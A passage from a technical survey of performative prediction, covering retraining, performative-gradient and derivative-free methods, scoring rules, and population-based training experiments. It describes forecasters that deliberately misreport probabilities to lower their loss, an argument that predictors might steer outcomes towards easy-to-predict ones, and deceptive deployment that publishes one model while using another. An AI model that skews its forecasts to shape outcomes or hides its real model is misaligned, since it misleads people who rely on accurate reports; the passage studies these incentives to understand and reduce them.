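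Treutlein and Hudson use a stricter benchmark. They compare the forecaster in each round with an expert who knows f and the current report p, and who therefore reports the true probability f(p). With the Brier loss, the forecaster's expected regret in that round is its squared error, (p − f(p))², so average regret shrinks to zero if and only if average prediction error does. The reports do not have to converge. A forecaster could switch between several fixed points forever and still have no regret, because f(p) = p at each of them.

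Neither definition rewards influence, because both score the benchmark on outcomes that the forecaster's own reports produced. A different choice of benchmark or outcomes can bring influence back:

| Benchmark | Outcomes used to score it | What low average regret requires |
|---|---|---|
| The best single report | Those that followed the forecaster's reports | A stable mixture |
| The true probability in each round | Those that followed the forecaster's reports | Accurate reports |
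| The best single report | Those that it would have caused itself | A loss as low as the performative optimum |
| An expert who foresees every outcome | Those that followed the forecaster's reports | A loss near zero |

The last row is a problem even though it uses the same outcomes as the first two. An expert who foresees everything always has a Brier loss of zero, so regret against that expert equals the forecaster's own loss. A forecaster that minimises this regret over all possible reports will choose 0.20 in the drift example, because that report has the lowest loss.

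### Accurate forecasts of a bad outcome

When several reports would come true, retraining can settle on a harmful one. The bank example has the response function f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9). Its slope is 0.4 at the 10% fixed point, 0.64 at the 90% one and 1.225 at the 60% one. Refitting therefore draws nearby reports towards 10% or 90%, and pushes them away from 60%. Two forecasters that start a percentage point either side of 60% soon part ways:

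| Number of refits | Report after starting at 0.61 | Report after starting at 0.59 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.610 | 0.590 |
| 10 | 0.670 | 0.519 |
| 15 | 0.759 | 0.367 |
| 20 | 0.858 | 0.135 |
| 24 | 0.891 | 0.101 |

At each upward step, the new model corrects a real error in the old one. When the published forecast is 0.61, a run happens slightly more than 61% of the time, so the next model reports a slightly higher number, which frightens a few more depositors. By the end of the process, the forecaster is almost perfectly accurate and the bank is almost certain to fail. Smaller steps would take longer to reach the same two end points. Oesterheld and colleagues observe that which fixed point such procedures reach depends on accidents such as the starting point, because the procedures do not choose a fixed point to improve the score.

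Retraining in the bank example did not favor an outcome because it was easy to predict, although both ends are easier to predict than the 60% in the middle. This is clear if the fixed points are moved to 10%, 30% and 50%, with the same form of response. A forecaster that starts at 0.31 then climbs to 0.50, and its expected Brier loss rises from about 0.21 to 0.25, the highest that an accurate forecaster can have. A forecast of 10% would also have been accurate, with an expected loss of only 0.09.

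In an exchange on the Alignment Forum, one contributor argued that a powerful predictor would come to behave like an agent. Its predictions would affect the world, so to be accurate it would have to make predictions that came true once made. In a complex world many outcomes could be brought about this way, some easier to predict than others, and training for accuracy would favour a predictor that picked the easier ones. In the contributor's example, two colleagues in an AI laboratory distrust each other and consult the system about each other's plans. A forecast of betrayal would cause a feud and a forecast of support would reconcile them, and the system would choose whichever outcome was easier to predict.

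Another participant objected that the simplest ways of finding such predictions do not look for the one with the lowest loss. The contributor answered that a neural network would search for fixed points internally, and that training would shape this search to favour low loss, as it does everything else in the network. The other participant replied with a procedure that starts with some report, samples many outcomes, moves the report 1% of the way towards what they show, and repeats. In the participant's example with two attracting fixed points, this procedure settled on the one with the higher loss, and the participant expected a neural network to do the same there.

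The contributor later withdrew the argument. Suppose a model writes two kinds of prediction, A and B, each of which comes true when published, and it currently writes A 70% of the time. The next batch of training data will then be 70% A and 30% B. A model that fits those data will get better at predicting both kinds of event but will keep the same proportions, even if B is much easier to predict. The contributor still expected simpler fixed points to become somewhat more likely, because networks learn simple patterns more readily, but no longer regarded this as optimisation.

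In the A-or-B case, the response is f(p) = p, so every report is a fixed point. With finite batches of data, the share of A would drift at random because nothing would return it to any particular value. If the model always matched the latest batch, it would eventually write only A or only B. The probability of ending with only A would be 70%, A's starting share, regardless of which was easier to predict.

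Random error can nevertheless favour predictable outcomes a little. If each update uses a single outcome and a step of constant size, the report jumps around more at a fixed point near 50%, where outcomes vary most, than at one near 0% or 100%. It is therefore more likely to leave the range from which it would return to that point. This effect weakens as the steps shrink, and the shape of f or the starting point can easily outweigh it.

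The withdrawn argument holds for procedures that compare whole models by their performance, as commenters on the original post noted about random search. A company could introduce such a comparison by accident if it retrained the drift forecaster from several starting points and released the final version with the lowest live loss. It would gain almost nothing in this case, since all the versions end near 0.30. If the fixed points were at 10%, 30% and 50%, the company would systematically release the forecaster that makes the event rare. Whether a network could learn to seek easy outcomes without such selection depends on how it generalises beyond its training data.

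Treutlein and Hudson therefore see most promise in cases where the only fixed point is safe, or where most fixed points are. For the bank, that would mean changing how depositors respond. If deposit insurance made them ignore the forecast, f would be flat, and retraining would reach the only accurate report in one round, wherever it started.

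## Training on the full performative gradient

Retraining leads to 0.30 in the drift example because it follows only the accuracy term of the gradient. To reach the lowest loss, a trainer must add the influence term, which under the Brier loss is f′(p)(1 − 2p). The trainer can compute 1 − 2p from the prediction alone but must estimate the slope f′ from data, and a single published report gives no information about it. Methods that follow the full gradient differ mainly in how they estimate f′.

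### Performative gradient descent

In the first of their two 2021 papers, Izzo and colleagues introduced *performative gradient descent*, or PerfGD. The trainer first takes a few ordinary gradient steps and keeps a record of each published model and the outcomes that followed it. After that, each round has four parts:

1. Publish the current model and collect outcomes.
2. Compute the accuracy term from those outcomes, as in ordinary training.
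3. Estimate f′ by comparing how much outcomes and parameters changed across recent models, and use it to compute the influence term.
4. Move the parameters downhill along the sum of the two terms.

A forecaster that starts at 0.30 in the drift example gets stuck in the opening phase. The accuracy term is zero there, so the ordinary steps leave the published report unchanged and there are no changes to compare. Hamaguchi, Hikima and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems*, found the same failure in a test problem whose ordinary gradient is zero at the starting point. PerfGD stayed near its initial loss, although the full gradient pointed to better models.

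The trainer therefore has to publish a second report on purpose. Suppose it is 0.40, and the event then happens on 32.5% of days. The estimated slope is (0.325 − 0.300)/(0.40 − 0.30) = 0.25, which is correct. With a learning rate of 0.5, descent from 0.30 goes as follows:

| Published report | True probability | Accuracy term | Influence term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3000 | 0.3000 | 0 | 0.1000 | 0.1000 |
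| 0.2500 | 0.2875 | −0.0750 | 0.1250 | 0.0500 |
| 0.2250 | 0.2813 | −0.1125 | 0.1375 | 0.0250 |
| 0.2125 | 0.2781 | −0.1313 | 0.1438 | 0.0125 |
| 0.2000 (limit) | 0.2750 | −0.1500 | 0.1500 | 0 |

The first step makes an exactly correct forecaster wrong by almost four percentage points. Each later step adds a little more error, until the two terms cancel.

The table assumes a perfect estimate of the slope. With 1,000 days of outcomes for each of the two reports, the standard error would be about 0.21, nearly as large as the slope itself. If the trainer kept an estimate one standard error too low, the report would settle at about 0.29, and if the estimate were one standard error too high, it would settle at 0. Publishing 0.80 instead of 0.40 as the second report would reduce the standard error to about 0.04 and narrow the range of end points to roughly 0.17 to 0.22. But the trainer would have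 to publish a very bad forecast for 1,000 days, and the change works this well only because f is a straight line. If f were curved, its average slope between 0.30 and 0.80 could differ a lot from its slope at 0.30. The error bound that Izzo and colleagues prove contains the same trade-off. One part of the bound grows with the step size because of curvature, and another shrinks because the effects of larger moves are easier to distinguish from noise.

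The convergence proof for performative gradient descent (PerfGD) covers a model with one parameter and normally distributed outcomes of fixed variance. It also assumes that the loss is convex once the model's influence on outcomes is counted. In simulations, the method also worked in more complicated cases. On a synthetic spam filter, where spammers adapt to the filter and other senders do not, PerfGD reached a loss about 9% lower than repeated gradient descent. On a regression problem whose stable and optimal models were far apart, it reduced the loss by more than a factor of ten.

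PerfGD needs at least as many past models as the model has parameters, so it can't be applied directly to large neural networks. Estimating how outcomes respond to predictions is easier if each outcome responds only to the prediction about it, because the trainer can then estimate one response per kind of case, regardless of how many parameters the model has. But Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that data from a single model are generally not enough, because that model gave each kind of case only one prediction.

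In their second paper, Izzo and colleagues adapt PerfGD to populations that react slowly. In this version, the trainer must also estimate how the data respond to the population's previous state before computing the gradient of the long-run loss.

### Two estimators of the influence term

If the trainer knows f′, they can calculate the influence term exactly for a yes-or-no event. For more complex outcomes, such as customers' demand for many products, they usually have to estimate the term from a sample.

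One method uses the *score-function identity*. It weights each observed loss by how fast the logarithm of that outcome's probability rises with q. For a yes-or-no event the weight is 1/q if the event happens and −1/(1 − q) if it does not. At a report of 0.30, the loss is 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 otherwise, and the weights are 3.33 and −1.43. The average of loss times weight is

0.30 × 0.49 × 3.33 − 0.70 × 0.09 × 1.43 = 0.40,

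and multiplying by the slope of 0.25 gives the influence term, 0.10. Policy gradients in reinforcement learning use the same identity, applied to the model's sampled reports instead of to outcomes. The trainer must know the family of probability distributions that outcomes come from, because the weights depend on it.

*Reparametrisation* instead treats each outcome as a random quantity with a fixed distribution, which the model then shifts. Suppose a company publishes a sales forecast θ, and sales are z = U + bθ, where U is what sales would have been after a forecast of zero. Differentiating the squared loss (z − θ)² through z gives 2b(z − θ), and its average over observed sales is the influence term. The trainer needs to know b but not the distribution of U.

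*Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift* (Cyffers, Atif and colleagues, 2024) generalised this to any smooth, reversible transformation of the data and compared the two estimators on a problem with normally distributed data. The variance of the score-function estimate grows with the square of the number of dimensions. With 100 dimensions and a model that is right on average, the paper's formulas give a variance 2,652 times that of the reparametrisation estimate. Subtracting the best constant from the loss, a standard way to reduce variance, lowers the ratio to 51.

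Reparametrisation does not work directly for a yes-or-no event. The event can be modelled as happening whenever a random number U between 0 and 1 falls below f(p). But for a given U, the outcome then stays at 0 or 1 as p changes, except where it jumps from one to the other. Its derivative is zero on either side of the jump, so differentiating through the outcome would lose the influence term.

### Learning the response first

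*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) proposes a two-stage method that separates learning from optimisation. The trainer first publishes many randomly chosen models and fits a formula for how the data respond to them, then minimises the expected loss under that formula without further deployments. In the drift example, the trainer would publish various reports, fit a straight line to the resulting frequencies, and obtain roughly f(p) = 0.225 + 0.25p. The trainer could then calculate that a report of 0.20 minimises the expected Brier loss before anyone has published that report.

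Miller and colleagues analyse the case in which the model's parameters shift the data linearly. If the model has d parameters and the data have a similar number of dimensions, the two-stage method needs a number of samples proportional to d/Δ to come within Δ of the lowest loss. Generic derivative-free methods need about d²/Δ². In simulated lending, where applicants adjust their features to suit the model, the two-stage method converged after a few thousand samples, while a derivative-free method had not fully converged after a million. Both methods gave more accurate models than retraining when applicants responded weakly. When applicants responded very strongly, the two-stage method lost only a little accuracy, retraining stopped improving early, and the team could not get the derivative-free method to work.

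The weakness of the two-stage method is that its formula may not fit the data. In experiments by Hamaguchi and colleagues, a version that assumed a linear response was the fastest of all methods when the response was linear. On the problem where PerfGD got stuck, the same version made some progress and then stalled because its formula did not fit.

Hamaguchi and colleagues' method assumes much less about the response, only that it is smooth. In each round it publishes the current model and two variants for each parameter, with that parameter slightly raised in one and slightly lowered in the other. The variants show the local slope directly, so the method cannot get stuck for lack of variety in the published models. Its convergence guarantee covers yes-or-no outcomes, counts and many other kinds of data. The guarantee does not require a convex loss, but without convexity the method may stop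 at a point that is not the optimum. Each round takes 2n + 1 deployments for n parameters. A second version needs fewer because it updates one parameter's slope at a time and reuses the others. It also did well in all four of the team's synthetic problems, but it has no proof of convergence. Both versions depend on measuring small differences between outcomes, so they become unreliable when the response is weak.

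| Method | What the trainer must know | What the trainer must observe |
|---|---|---|
| PerfGD with the score-function identity | The family of outcome distributions | Outcomes under several recent models |
| Reparametrisation | How the model transforms the data | Outcomes under the current model |
| Two-stage method | The general form of the response, such as a linear shift | Outcomes under many random models |
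| Method of Hamaguchi and colleagues | The family of outcome distributions | Outcomes under the current model and two variants per parameter |

### When descent reaches the optimum

Following the gradient, even when it is exact, may not lead to the optimum from every starting point. It is guaranteed to reach the optimum if the loss is convex when the model's influence on the data is included. Convexity on fixed data does not by itself ensure this. Miller and colleagues prove that it does if ε is at most γ/(2β), half the threshold for retraining, and the response meets a further condition. The data produced by averaging two models' parameters must never give any model a higher loss than a mixture of the data from the two. A yes-or-no event meets this condition if its probability is a linear function of the report. Under the Brier loss, the threshold is then a slope of one half.

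Full-gradient descent can drive predictions to 0 or 1 when the outcome responds more steeply to them. Suppose that publication pulls the probability six tenths of the way towards the published number, so that f(p) = 0.12 + 0.6p. Retraining still converges to the only fixed point, 0.30, where the expected loss is 0.21. But the expected loss with influence counted is highest at 0.90 and falls on either side. Full-gradient descent from 0.30 therefore ends at 0, where the loss is 0.12 and the true probability is also 12%. From 0.95 it ends at 1, where the loss is 0.28, higher than the 0.21 from honestly reporting 0.30.

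The loss in the bank example also has two local minima. One is the performatively optimal report of 100%, which full-gradient descent reaches from the fixed points at 60% and 90%. Descent from the 10% fixed point ends at a report of about 3%, where the true probability is 8.2%. At both minima, the forecaster exaggerates in the direction that makes the outcome more certain. The starting point still determines whether the bank is likely to survive.

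The loss can stay convex even when a model strongly influences what it predicts. In an example by Miller and colleagues, a model predicts the margin of an election, and the margin shifts linearly with the model's parameters. The squared loss is convex however large the shift. Cyffers and colleagues obtain a similar result for classifiers that people try to game. They assume that only members of the unfavoured group, such as applicants a lender would reject, change their features. The loss is then convex for effects of any strength, as long as people's response to a more accurate classifier makes classification harder.

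### How inaccurate the optimal report is

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for a randomly drawn f, an optimal report strictly between 0 and 1 almost never equals the probability it brings about. The two gradient terms explain why. The accuracy term is zero at a fixed point, where the report does equal that probability, and the two terms sum to zero at an interior optimum. A report that is both must therefore have an influence term of zero too. After a slight change to f, the influence term would usually no longer be zero at a fixed point.

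Setting the sum to zero also gives the size of the error. For one event under the Brier loss, an interior optimum satisfies

p − f(p) = f′(p) × (p − ½).

In the drift example, the error is 0.25 × (0.20 − 0.50) = −0.075, the shortfall of 7.5 percentage points. The error is largest when the public responds strongly and the report is far from 0.5. Because a report can differ from 0.5 by at most 0.5, a response with slope 0.25 can make the optimal report wrong by at most 12.5 percentage points.

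Oesterheld and colleagues prove an upper bound of this kind for any number of outcomes and any strictly proper score that is smooth enough. The bound is the strength of the response times the steepness of the score's expected value for accurate reports, divided by that value's curvature. Steepness measures how much the forecaster gains by making the outcome more predictable, and curvature measures how heavily the score punishes error. If the response has a slope of at most L, with L below 1, the distance between the optimal report and the single fixed point is at most the error bound divided by 1 − L. In the drift example this limit is 0.075/0.75 = 0.10, which equals the actual distance, from 0.20 to 0.30.

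To see how large the errors typically are, the team simulated forecasts over five outcomes. They generated 1,000 random linear responses, dropped 52 that took more than two minutes to solve, and computed the optimal report under the Brier score for the other 948. The mean straight-line distance from the optimal report was 0.100 to the true probabilities and 0.152 to the fixed point. A distance of 0.100 could mean that one of the five probabilities is about seven points too high and another seven points too low. The median error was smaller, 0.076, because a minority of environments produced large errors. The position of the fixed point affected the size of the error more than the strength of the response did. Substantial errors therefore don't require a contrived response, but the simulation can't establish how common they would be in practice, because its responses were random rather than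 based on measurements of how the public reacts to forecasts.

A forecast can also strongly affect the outcome without creating any reward for misreporting. In the sales example, the forecast changes average sales but not their variance, so the true forecast has the lowest expected squared error. Miller and colleagues describe a case in which the forecast changes only the variance. Suppose sales average 10 whatever the company forecasts, but their standard deviation is half the forecast. The true forecast of 10 then has an expected squared error of 25. A forecast of 8 has an expected squared error of 20, because it is wrong by 2 but reduces the standard deviation from 5 to 4.

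### Scoring rules that reduce the error

Oesterheld and colleagues show that, for two outcomes, a designer who knows a limit on the slope of f can choose a score under which even a forecaster that takes its influence into account reports almost the truth. The score's curvature must be large compared with its steepness everywhere, which an exponential function achieves. If the steepness is proportional to e^(kp), it is always 1/k times the curvature, and the error is at most the slope of f divided by k. In the drift example, k = 25 would reduce the error to one percentage point.

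Such a score penalizes misreports very unevenly. With k = 25, the penalty for a small misreport is about 65 times as large when the true probability is two thirds as when it is one half, and nearly 500 million times as large at 0.9 as at 0.1. Training on this score would put almost no pressure on a model to be accurate about unlikely events. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every score with a comparably tight guarantee has this defect, and that the unevenness grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

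The exponential score doesn't remove preferences between fixed points either. For the bank, a version that is steepest near 1 would favour a report close to 90%, and its mirror image would favour one close to 10%. A designer who knew which outcome was better could choose the version that favours it, but the forecaster would still be using its report to influence the outcome.

With three or more outcomes, the guarantee is impossible. For three outcomes and a weak response, the team proves that the worst-case error is at least proportional to the strength of the response for any proper score. The Brier score already keeps the error below a constant multiple of that strength, so another proper score could improve on it only by a constant factor.

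### How far apart stable and optimal models can be

The choice between retraining and the full gradient matters little when stable and optimal models are close together. Perdomo and colleagues proved in 2020 that every stable model lies within 2Kε/γ of every optimal one, where K is the fastest rate at which the loss can change as the data change. As before, ε is the sensitivity of the data and γ is the curvature of the loss. In the drift example, K is 1, ε is 0.25 and γ is 2, so the bound is 0.25, and the actual distance is 0.10.

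Miller and colleagues show that the bound can be too loose to be useful. In their example, a model has one parameter θ between −10 and 10, the outcome z always equals 0.75θ, and the loss is θ²/2 − θz. If z is held fixed, the loss is lowest at θ = z, so each round of retraining multiplies θ by 0.75 and the model converges to 0. But when z changes with θ, the loss is θ²/2 − 0.75θ² = −0.25θ². This loss is highest at the stable model, θ = 0, where it is 0, and lowest at θ = −10 and θ = 10, where it is −25. Perdomo and colleagues' theorem still holds, but it guarantees only that the stable model is within 15 of a model with the lowest loss, and every model in the range is within 10 of the stable one anyway.

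This loss is not a proper score, and an honest forecast can even have the highest expected loss of any report. Suppose an event has a 50% chance, and publishing a forecast moves that probability 60% of the way towards the forecast. Retraining converges to 0.50, the only report that matches the event's probability after publication. Its expected Brier loss is 0.25, higher than any other report's. Reporting 0 or 1 gives an expected loss of 0.20, although either report is wrong by 20 percentage points.

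Farina and Perdomo illustrate that an optimal report can exist even when no report comes true. If an event happens only after a forecast below one half, the optimal report is exactly one half, which has a loss of 0.25, and the event never happens.

### Goal or manipulation

Izzo and colleagues argue that searching for stable models misses the primary objective of training, which is a low loss for the model in use. In their persuasive pricing example, the model is a list of prices, the loss is negative revenue, and demand falls as prices rise. Refitting treats the last observed demand as fixed, so it sets every price to the maximum allowed. Taking the response into account is ordinary good business, and the optimum isn't dishonest, because a price makes no claim about the world. Anagnostides and colleagues identify performative optima with *Stackelberg equilibria*, the standard economic model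 of a leader who commits to a choice while anticipating how others will respond.

Training that accounts for a model's influence can also benefit people other than the model's owner. Miller and colleagues suggest that a lender could add a penalty for defaults to its loss, so that training favours models that cause fewer of them. Such a penalty has no effect on retraining, because the penalty does not depend on the model once the data are held fixed. In the bank example, adding 1 to the loss whenever a run occurs moves the performatively optimal report from 100% to about 2%, and the true probability of a run is then 8.1% instead of 94.6%. Depositors would much prefer this, but the forecast would understate the probability of a run by about six percentage points.

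Oesterheld and colleagues start from the reader's need for an accurate forecast, so they consider an incentive faulty if the optimal report differs from the truth. They also object to a forecaster that chooses among true reports to get a better score. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what the output is for. Setting a price or filtering spam is a decision that one can judge by its results, whereas people use a probability to make their own decisions and need it to be accurate.

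*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes hospital models that predict whether a patient will be readmitted. A high-risk prediction can prompt follow-up care that keeps the patient out of hospital, so the hospital wants the prediction to have an effect. But a prediction that a patient will probably die can lead doctors to withdraw treatment, which causes the death. The paper cites the philosopher Donal Khosrowi, who distinguishes *appraisal*, the view that such effects are potentially good, from *mitigation*, the view that they should be counteracted. Khosrowi finds neither satisfactory, because the first may let values undermine a model's credibility and the second may give up real benefits.

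An owner that cares only about its loss may go beyond the performative optimum by showing the public one model and using another. Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues (2026) study institutions that do this in *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction*. In the drift example, a forecaster could publish 0, which lowers the true probability to 22.5%, and privately use the correct figure of 0.225. Its expected loss would be 0.174, against 0.205 at the performative optimum, because the loss would be computed on the accurate private forecast instead of the published one. Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues also let institutions include the deception's harm to users in their own objective. They find that this voluntary restraint does not protect users enough, and they call for rules that hold institutions accountable for deceptive deployment.

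## Derivative-free search and population-based training

The performative gradient requires an estimate of how outcomes respond to a report. A trainer can reach the false report of 0.20 without that estimate by trying several forecasters on live events and keeping the one with the lowest loss. Random search draws the candidates at random. Evolutionary methods copy the best candidates with small random changes and discard the rest. Hyperparameter search varies training settings, such as the learning rate, and bandit methods decide how often to try each candidate as results come in. Neither the model nor the search program needs a formula for f, because the measured loss already includes the report's effect on the outcome.

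### Which outcomes each candidate meets

In the drift example, a report of 0.20 scores better than 0.30 in a live trial, where each report is scored on the outcomes that occur when it is published, but 0.30 scores better on archived data from days when 0.30 was published.

*Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* (Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) defines the *decoupled performative risk*, DPR(a, b), as the expected loss of model b on the outcomes that model a brings about. Both comparisons can be written with this function. The comparison in the archive is between DPR(0.30, 0.30) and DPR(0.30, 0.20), and the comparison in the live trial is between DPR(0.30, 0.30) and DPR(0.20, 0.20). Derivative-free search therefore does not by itself reward a predictor for influencing outcomes. A random search over archived outcomes ends at the frequency in the archive, just as supervised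 training does.

Comparing the two reports on the archive also takes far less data than the live trial. Both are scored on the same events, so luck affects their losses in similar ways. The expected difference reaches twice its standard error after about 340 days, whereas the live trial needs 17,000 days per report. A company that forecast 1,000 similar, independent events a day and split them evenly between the two reports could still run the live trial, because it would have enough outcomes in about five weeks.

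Showing the two reports to different people rewards influence only if each group has its own outcomes, as when a lender tries two models on two groups of applicants. If both reports are about the same event, the more accurate one has the lower expected loss. Suppose half the public sees 0.20, the other half sees 0.30, and the event responds to the average, 0.25, which makes its probability 0.2875. The expected loss is then 0.2125 for the report of 0.20 and 0.2050 for the report of 0.30.

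Hyperparameter search can make a system exploit the effects of its own predictions even if its model came from ordinary supervised training. Suppose a fixed model outputs 0.30 and a company publishes c times that number, where c is a setting meant to correct any tendency to overstate risk. The best value of c is 1 on archived data but two thirds on live outcomes, which the published number can affect. Tuning c on live outcomes therefore lowers the published number to 0.20. Inspecting the model's parameters would not reveal the problem, because the search changed only c.

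### Estimating the slope from losses alone

Blind comparison is slow when a model has many parameters. *Zeroth-order* methods use measured losses to estimate the full gradient, then take a descent step. *Partially Performative Prediction* analyses two versions. In the two-deployment version, the trainer picks a random direction, deploys one model shifted slightly in that direction and another shifted in the opposite direction, and compares their losses. Starting from 0.30 with shifts of 0.05, the reports 0.35 and 0.25 have expected losses of 0.21625 and 0.20625. Dividing the difference in loss by the distance of 0.10 between the reports gives a slope of 0.10. This equals the full gradient at 0.30, all of which comes from the influence term, although the trainer never measured how the event's probability responds.

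The one-deployment version dates from a 2005 paper on general optimisation by Flaxman, Kalai and McMahan. The trainer publishes either 0.35 or 0.25 at random, observes one outcome, and divides the loss by 0.05, flipping the sign if the published value was 0.25. The average of these estimates is also 0.10, but single estimates range from −11.25 to 8.45. Subtracting 0.21 from every loss first would leave the average unchanged and cut the variance by more than half. *Zeroth-Order Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Problems with Decision-Dependent Distributions* (2024) adds a variance-reduction parameter to this kind of estimate. A trainer who sees one person's outcome at a time has to accept the extra noise, because a person can't receive two treatments at once.

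If the expected loss is convex when the model's influence on the data is included, the versions with one and two deployments per round both approach the performative optimum. When only the model changes the data, the bounds in *Partially Performative Prediction* imply that halving the average excess loss takes about four times as many rounds with two deployments per round, and about sixteen times as many with one. If the world also changes for other reasons, the bounds grow with the total distance the optimum moves.

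Without convexity, the usual guarantee is only that the search finds a *near-stationary* model, one at which the full gradient is almost zero. Several papers extend this guarantee to harder settings:

- *Two-timescale Derivative Free Optimization for Performative Prediction with Markovian Data* (2023) treats data that respond gradually, with a memory of earlier models. *Nonlinear Performative Prediction* (2025) notes that its method reaches the performative optimum if the loss is convex.
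- *Stochastic Non-Smooth Non-Convex Optimization with Decision-Dependent Distributions* (2026) allows an expected loss with kinks. The navigation service's loss has one at a forecast of 0.45, where the probability of a jam reaches zero.
- *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats agents whose environment reacts to their *policy*, the rule by which they choose actions. Its method finds a near-stationary policy with high probability, and a nearly optimal one under a further condition.

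A near-stationary report need not be honest or optimal. In the drift example, the only stationary report is 0.20, which is not honest. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner warn that local search may settle on a poor solution in many natural cases. Full-gradient descent does so in the bank example when it starts at the honest report of 10%.

### Searching the whole range

Finding the optimum of a non-convex loss requires trying models that are far apart. This is a *bandit* problem, a name that comes from slot machines, where a player must learn which machine pays best while losing money on the others.

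Jagadeesan and colleagues' algorithm avoids many bad trials by reusing the outcomes of each deployment. The trainer observes these outcomes as well as the loss, so it can score every undeployed model on them. If the trainer also knows a limit on how strongly the data respond to the choice of model, each score bounds the loss that model would have if deployed.

In the drift example, suppose the trainer has published 0.30 for long enough to know that the event's probability is 0.30, and knows that f has a slope of at most 0.25. Scored against those outcomes, a report of 0.80 has an expected loss of 0.46. Publishing 0.80 could move the event's probability by at most 0.125, and therefore lower that loss by at most 0.125, to 0.335. This is still worse than the 0.21 from publishing 0.30, so the trainer can reject 0.80 without publishing it. The same calculation rejects every report below 0.05 or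 above 0.55. It does not reject 0.20, whose loss could be as low as 0.195. The trainer therefore has to publish reports within the remaining range, and the resulting outcomes lead the search to 0.20.

With enough deployments, the algorithm comes arbitrarily close to the performative optimum, even if the loss is not convex. But the number of deployments can be enormous. It depends on the *zooming dimension* d, which measures how many nearly optimal models the search has to tell apart and is at most the number of parameters. According to the bound, halving the excess loss takes 2^(d+2) times as many deployments, which is 8 times as many if d is 1 and 4,096 times as many if d is 10.

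In *Parameter-Free Algorithms for Performative Regret Minimization under Decision-Dependent Distributions* (2024), Park, Kwon and colleagues removed the need to know how strongly the data respond to the predictor. Their tree search also outperformed the earlier bandit method in their experiments. *Performative Prediction with Bandit Feedback* (2023) combines zeroth-order optimisation with a change of variables.

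All these methods pursue the performative optimum, unlike the no-regret algorithms that Farina and Perdomo studied, which reach a stable mixture.

### Selection added to an ordinary learner

The searches above are designed to find the lowest live loss. Krueger and colleagues tested whether a similar search can arise by accident when developers add population-based training to an algorithm that otherwise ignores its influence. Each member of the population learns normally for a fixed number of steps, called the interval. The training program then ranks the members, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. The copies include the models' parameters, so selection acts directly on the models' behavior.

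The first of the two tests is the small prediction task with two random numbers. If the model predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other is no longer random at the next step. The intended answer is zero, and models trained by gradient descent alone almost always learned it. With population-based training, large populations often learned to predict more than 0.5.

In the second test, an agent repeatedly plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action:

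| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current reward by 0.5 and lowers the next one by 1, so an agent that always defects averages −0.5 per round and one that always cooperates averages 0. The agent cannot see its previous action, and its policy is a single number, the probability of defecting. Krueger and colleagues trained it by policy gradient with no weight on future rewards, so it should have learned to defect. Cooperating would mean sacrificing current reward to improve its own future conditions, which the training was supposed to ignore.

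The plain policy-gradient agents learned to defect, as intended. Adding population-based training often produced agents that mostly cooperated, even with the same reward. In both tests, failures were more common with larger populations and shorter intervals between rounds of copying. Larger populations are more likely to contain an unusual member that does well by cooperating, and shorter intervals give the program more chances to copy it. Context swapping, which moves members between environments, prevented most of the failures.

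### Two ways to reward a later benefit

Krueger and colleagues proposed two explanations, each based on a property of population-based training, and tested each with an algorithm that had only that property. One property is a longer horizon. Over several steps, a member experiences the consequences of its own earlier actions, so selection at the end can favour members that prepared good conditions for themselves. To isolate this effect, they replaced population-based training with a second policy-gradient loop that maximised the total reward over an interval. Cooperation appeared only when the interval was longer than one step.

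Population-based training also produced cooperation with an interval of one step, which a longer horizon cannot explain. The other explanation is that a member's present policy is correlated with its present circumstances. A member that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so its current reward includes the benefit of its earlier cooperation.

An example adapted from Krueger and colleagues shows how this can preserve cooperation. Five members, each in its own copy of the game, all cooperate and receive 0. One switches to defecting and gets 0.5, so the program copies it over another member. In the next round, the original defector gets −0.5 because of its own earlier defection, while the new one gets 0.5. One round later, both defectors get −0.5 and the three cooperators still get 0, so the program starts to replace the defectors with copies of the cooperators. After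 two more rounds, all five members cooperate again, even though the program uses only one reward at a time.

The team used *Q-learning* to test the correlation without a population. This algorithm estimates the average reward for each action and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. The team set the weight on future rewards to zero and made the agent choose at random 10% of the time. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time.

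Q-learning's estimates pool rounds from different periods of training. The agent cooperated mostly during periods of steady cooperation, when the reward was 0, and defected mostly during periods of steady defection, when the reward was −0.5. If each action had been equally likely to follow cooperation or defection, the estimates would have been 0 for defecting and −0.5 for cooperating, and the agent would have defected. In the runs that failed the test, the two estimates instead stayed close together at about −0.07. Occasionally the agent defected at random after cooperating and earned 0.5, which made defecting look better. It then defected for a while, received −0.5 repeatedly, and went back to cooperating.

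The Q-learning result is fragile. In 30 runs, including the first five, ten agents mostly cooperated. The team started every agent in the cooperative state with an artificial memory of a bad reward for defecting, and without that start, every agent learned to defect. Once established, however, cooperation lasted through runs of 50,000 steps.

These results complicate the rule that an update must count later losses to reward influence on later data. Q-learning with no weight on the future and selection on a single step both ignore later losses, yet both can credit an action with a benefit that the same policy produced a moment earlier. A company could make the same mistake by running a separate version of a recommender in each country and copying the one with the best accuracy today. If one version had driven away its least predictable readers last month, it would have an advantage in today's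 comparison.

### A simulated recommender

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small neural network predicted which article each user would click, and the site used the network's predictions to choose the top article. Showing an article to a type of user increased that type's interest in the article's topic. Users also became more or less likely to return, depending on how much the top article interested them. The team trained 20 networks, each with its own copy of the site. In some runs, the program periodically copied the most accurate networks, and the team compared these runs with runs without copying.

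Selection made the networks accurate sooner. It also made the mix of users and their interests change faster, and the interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, a site typically had only one type of user left.

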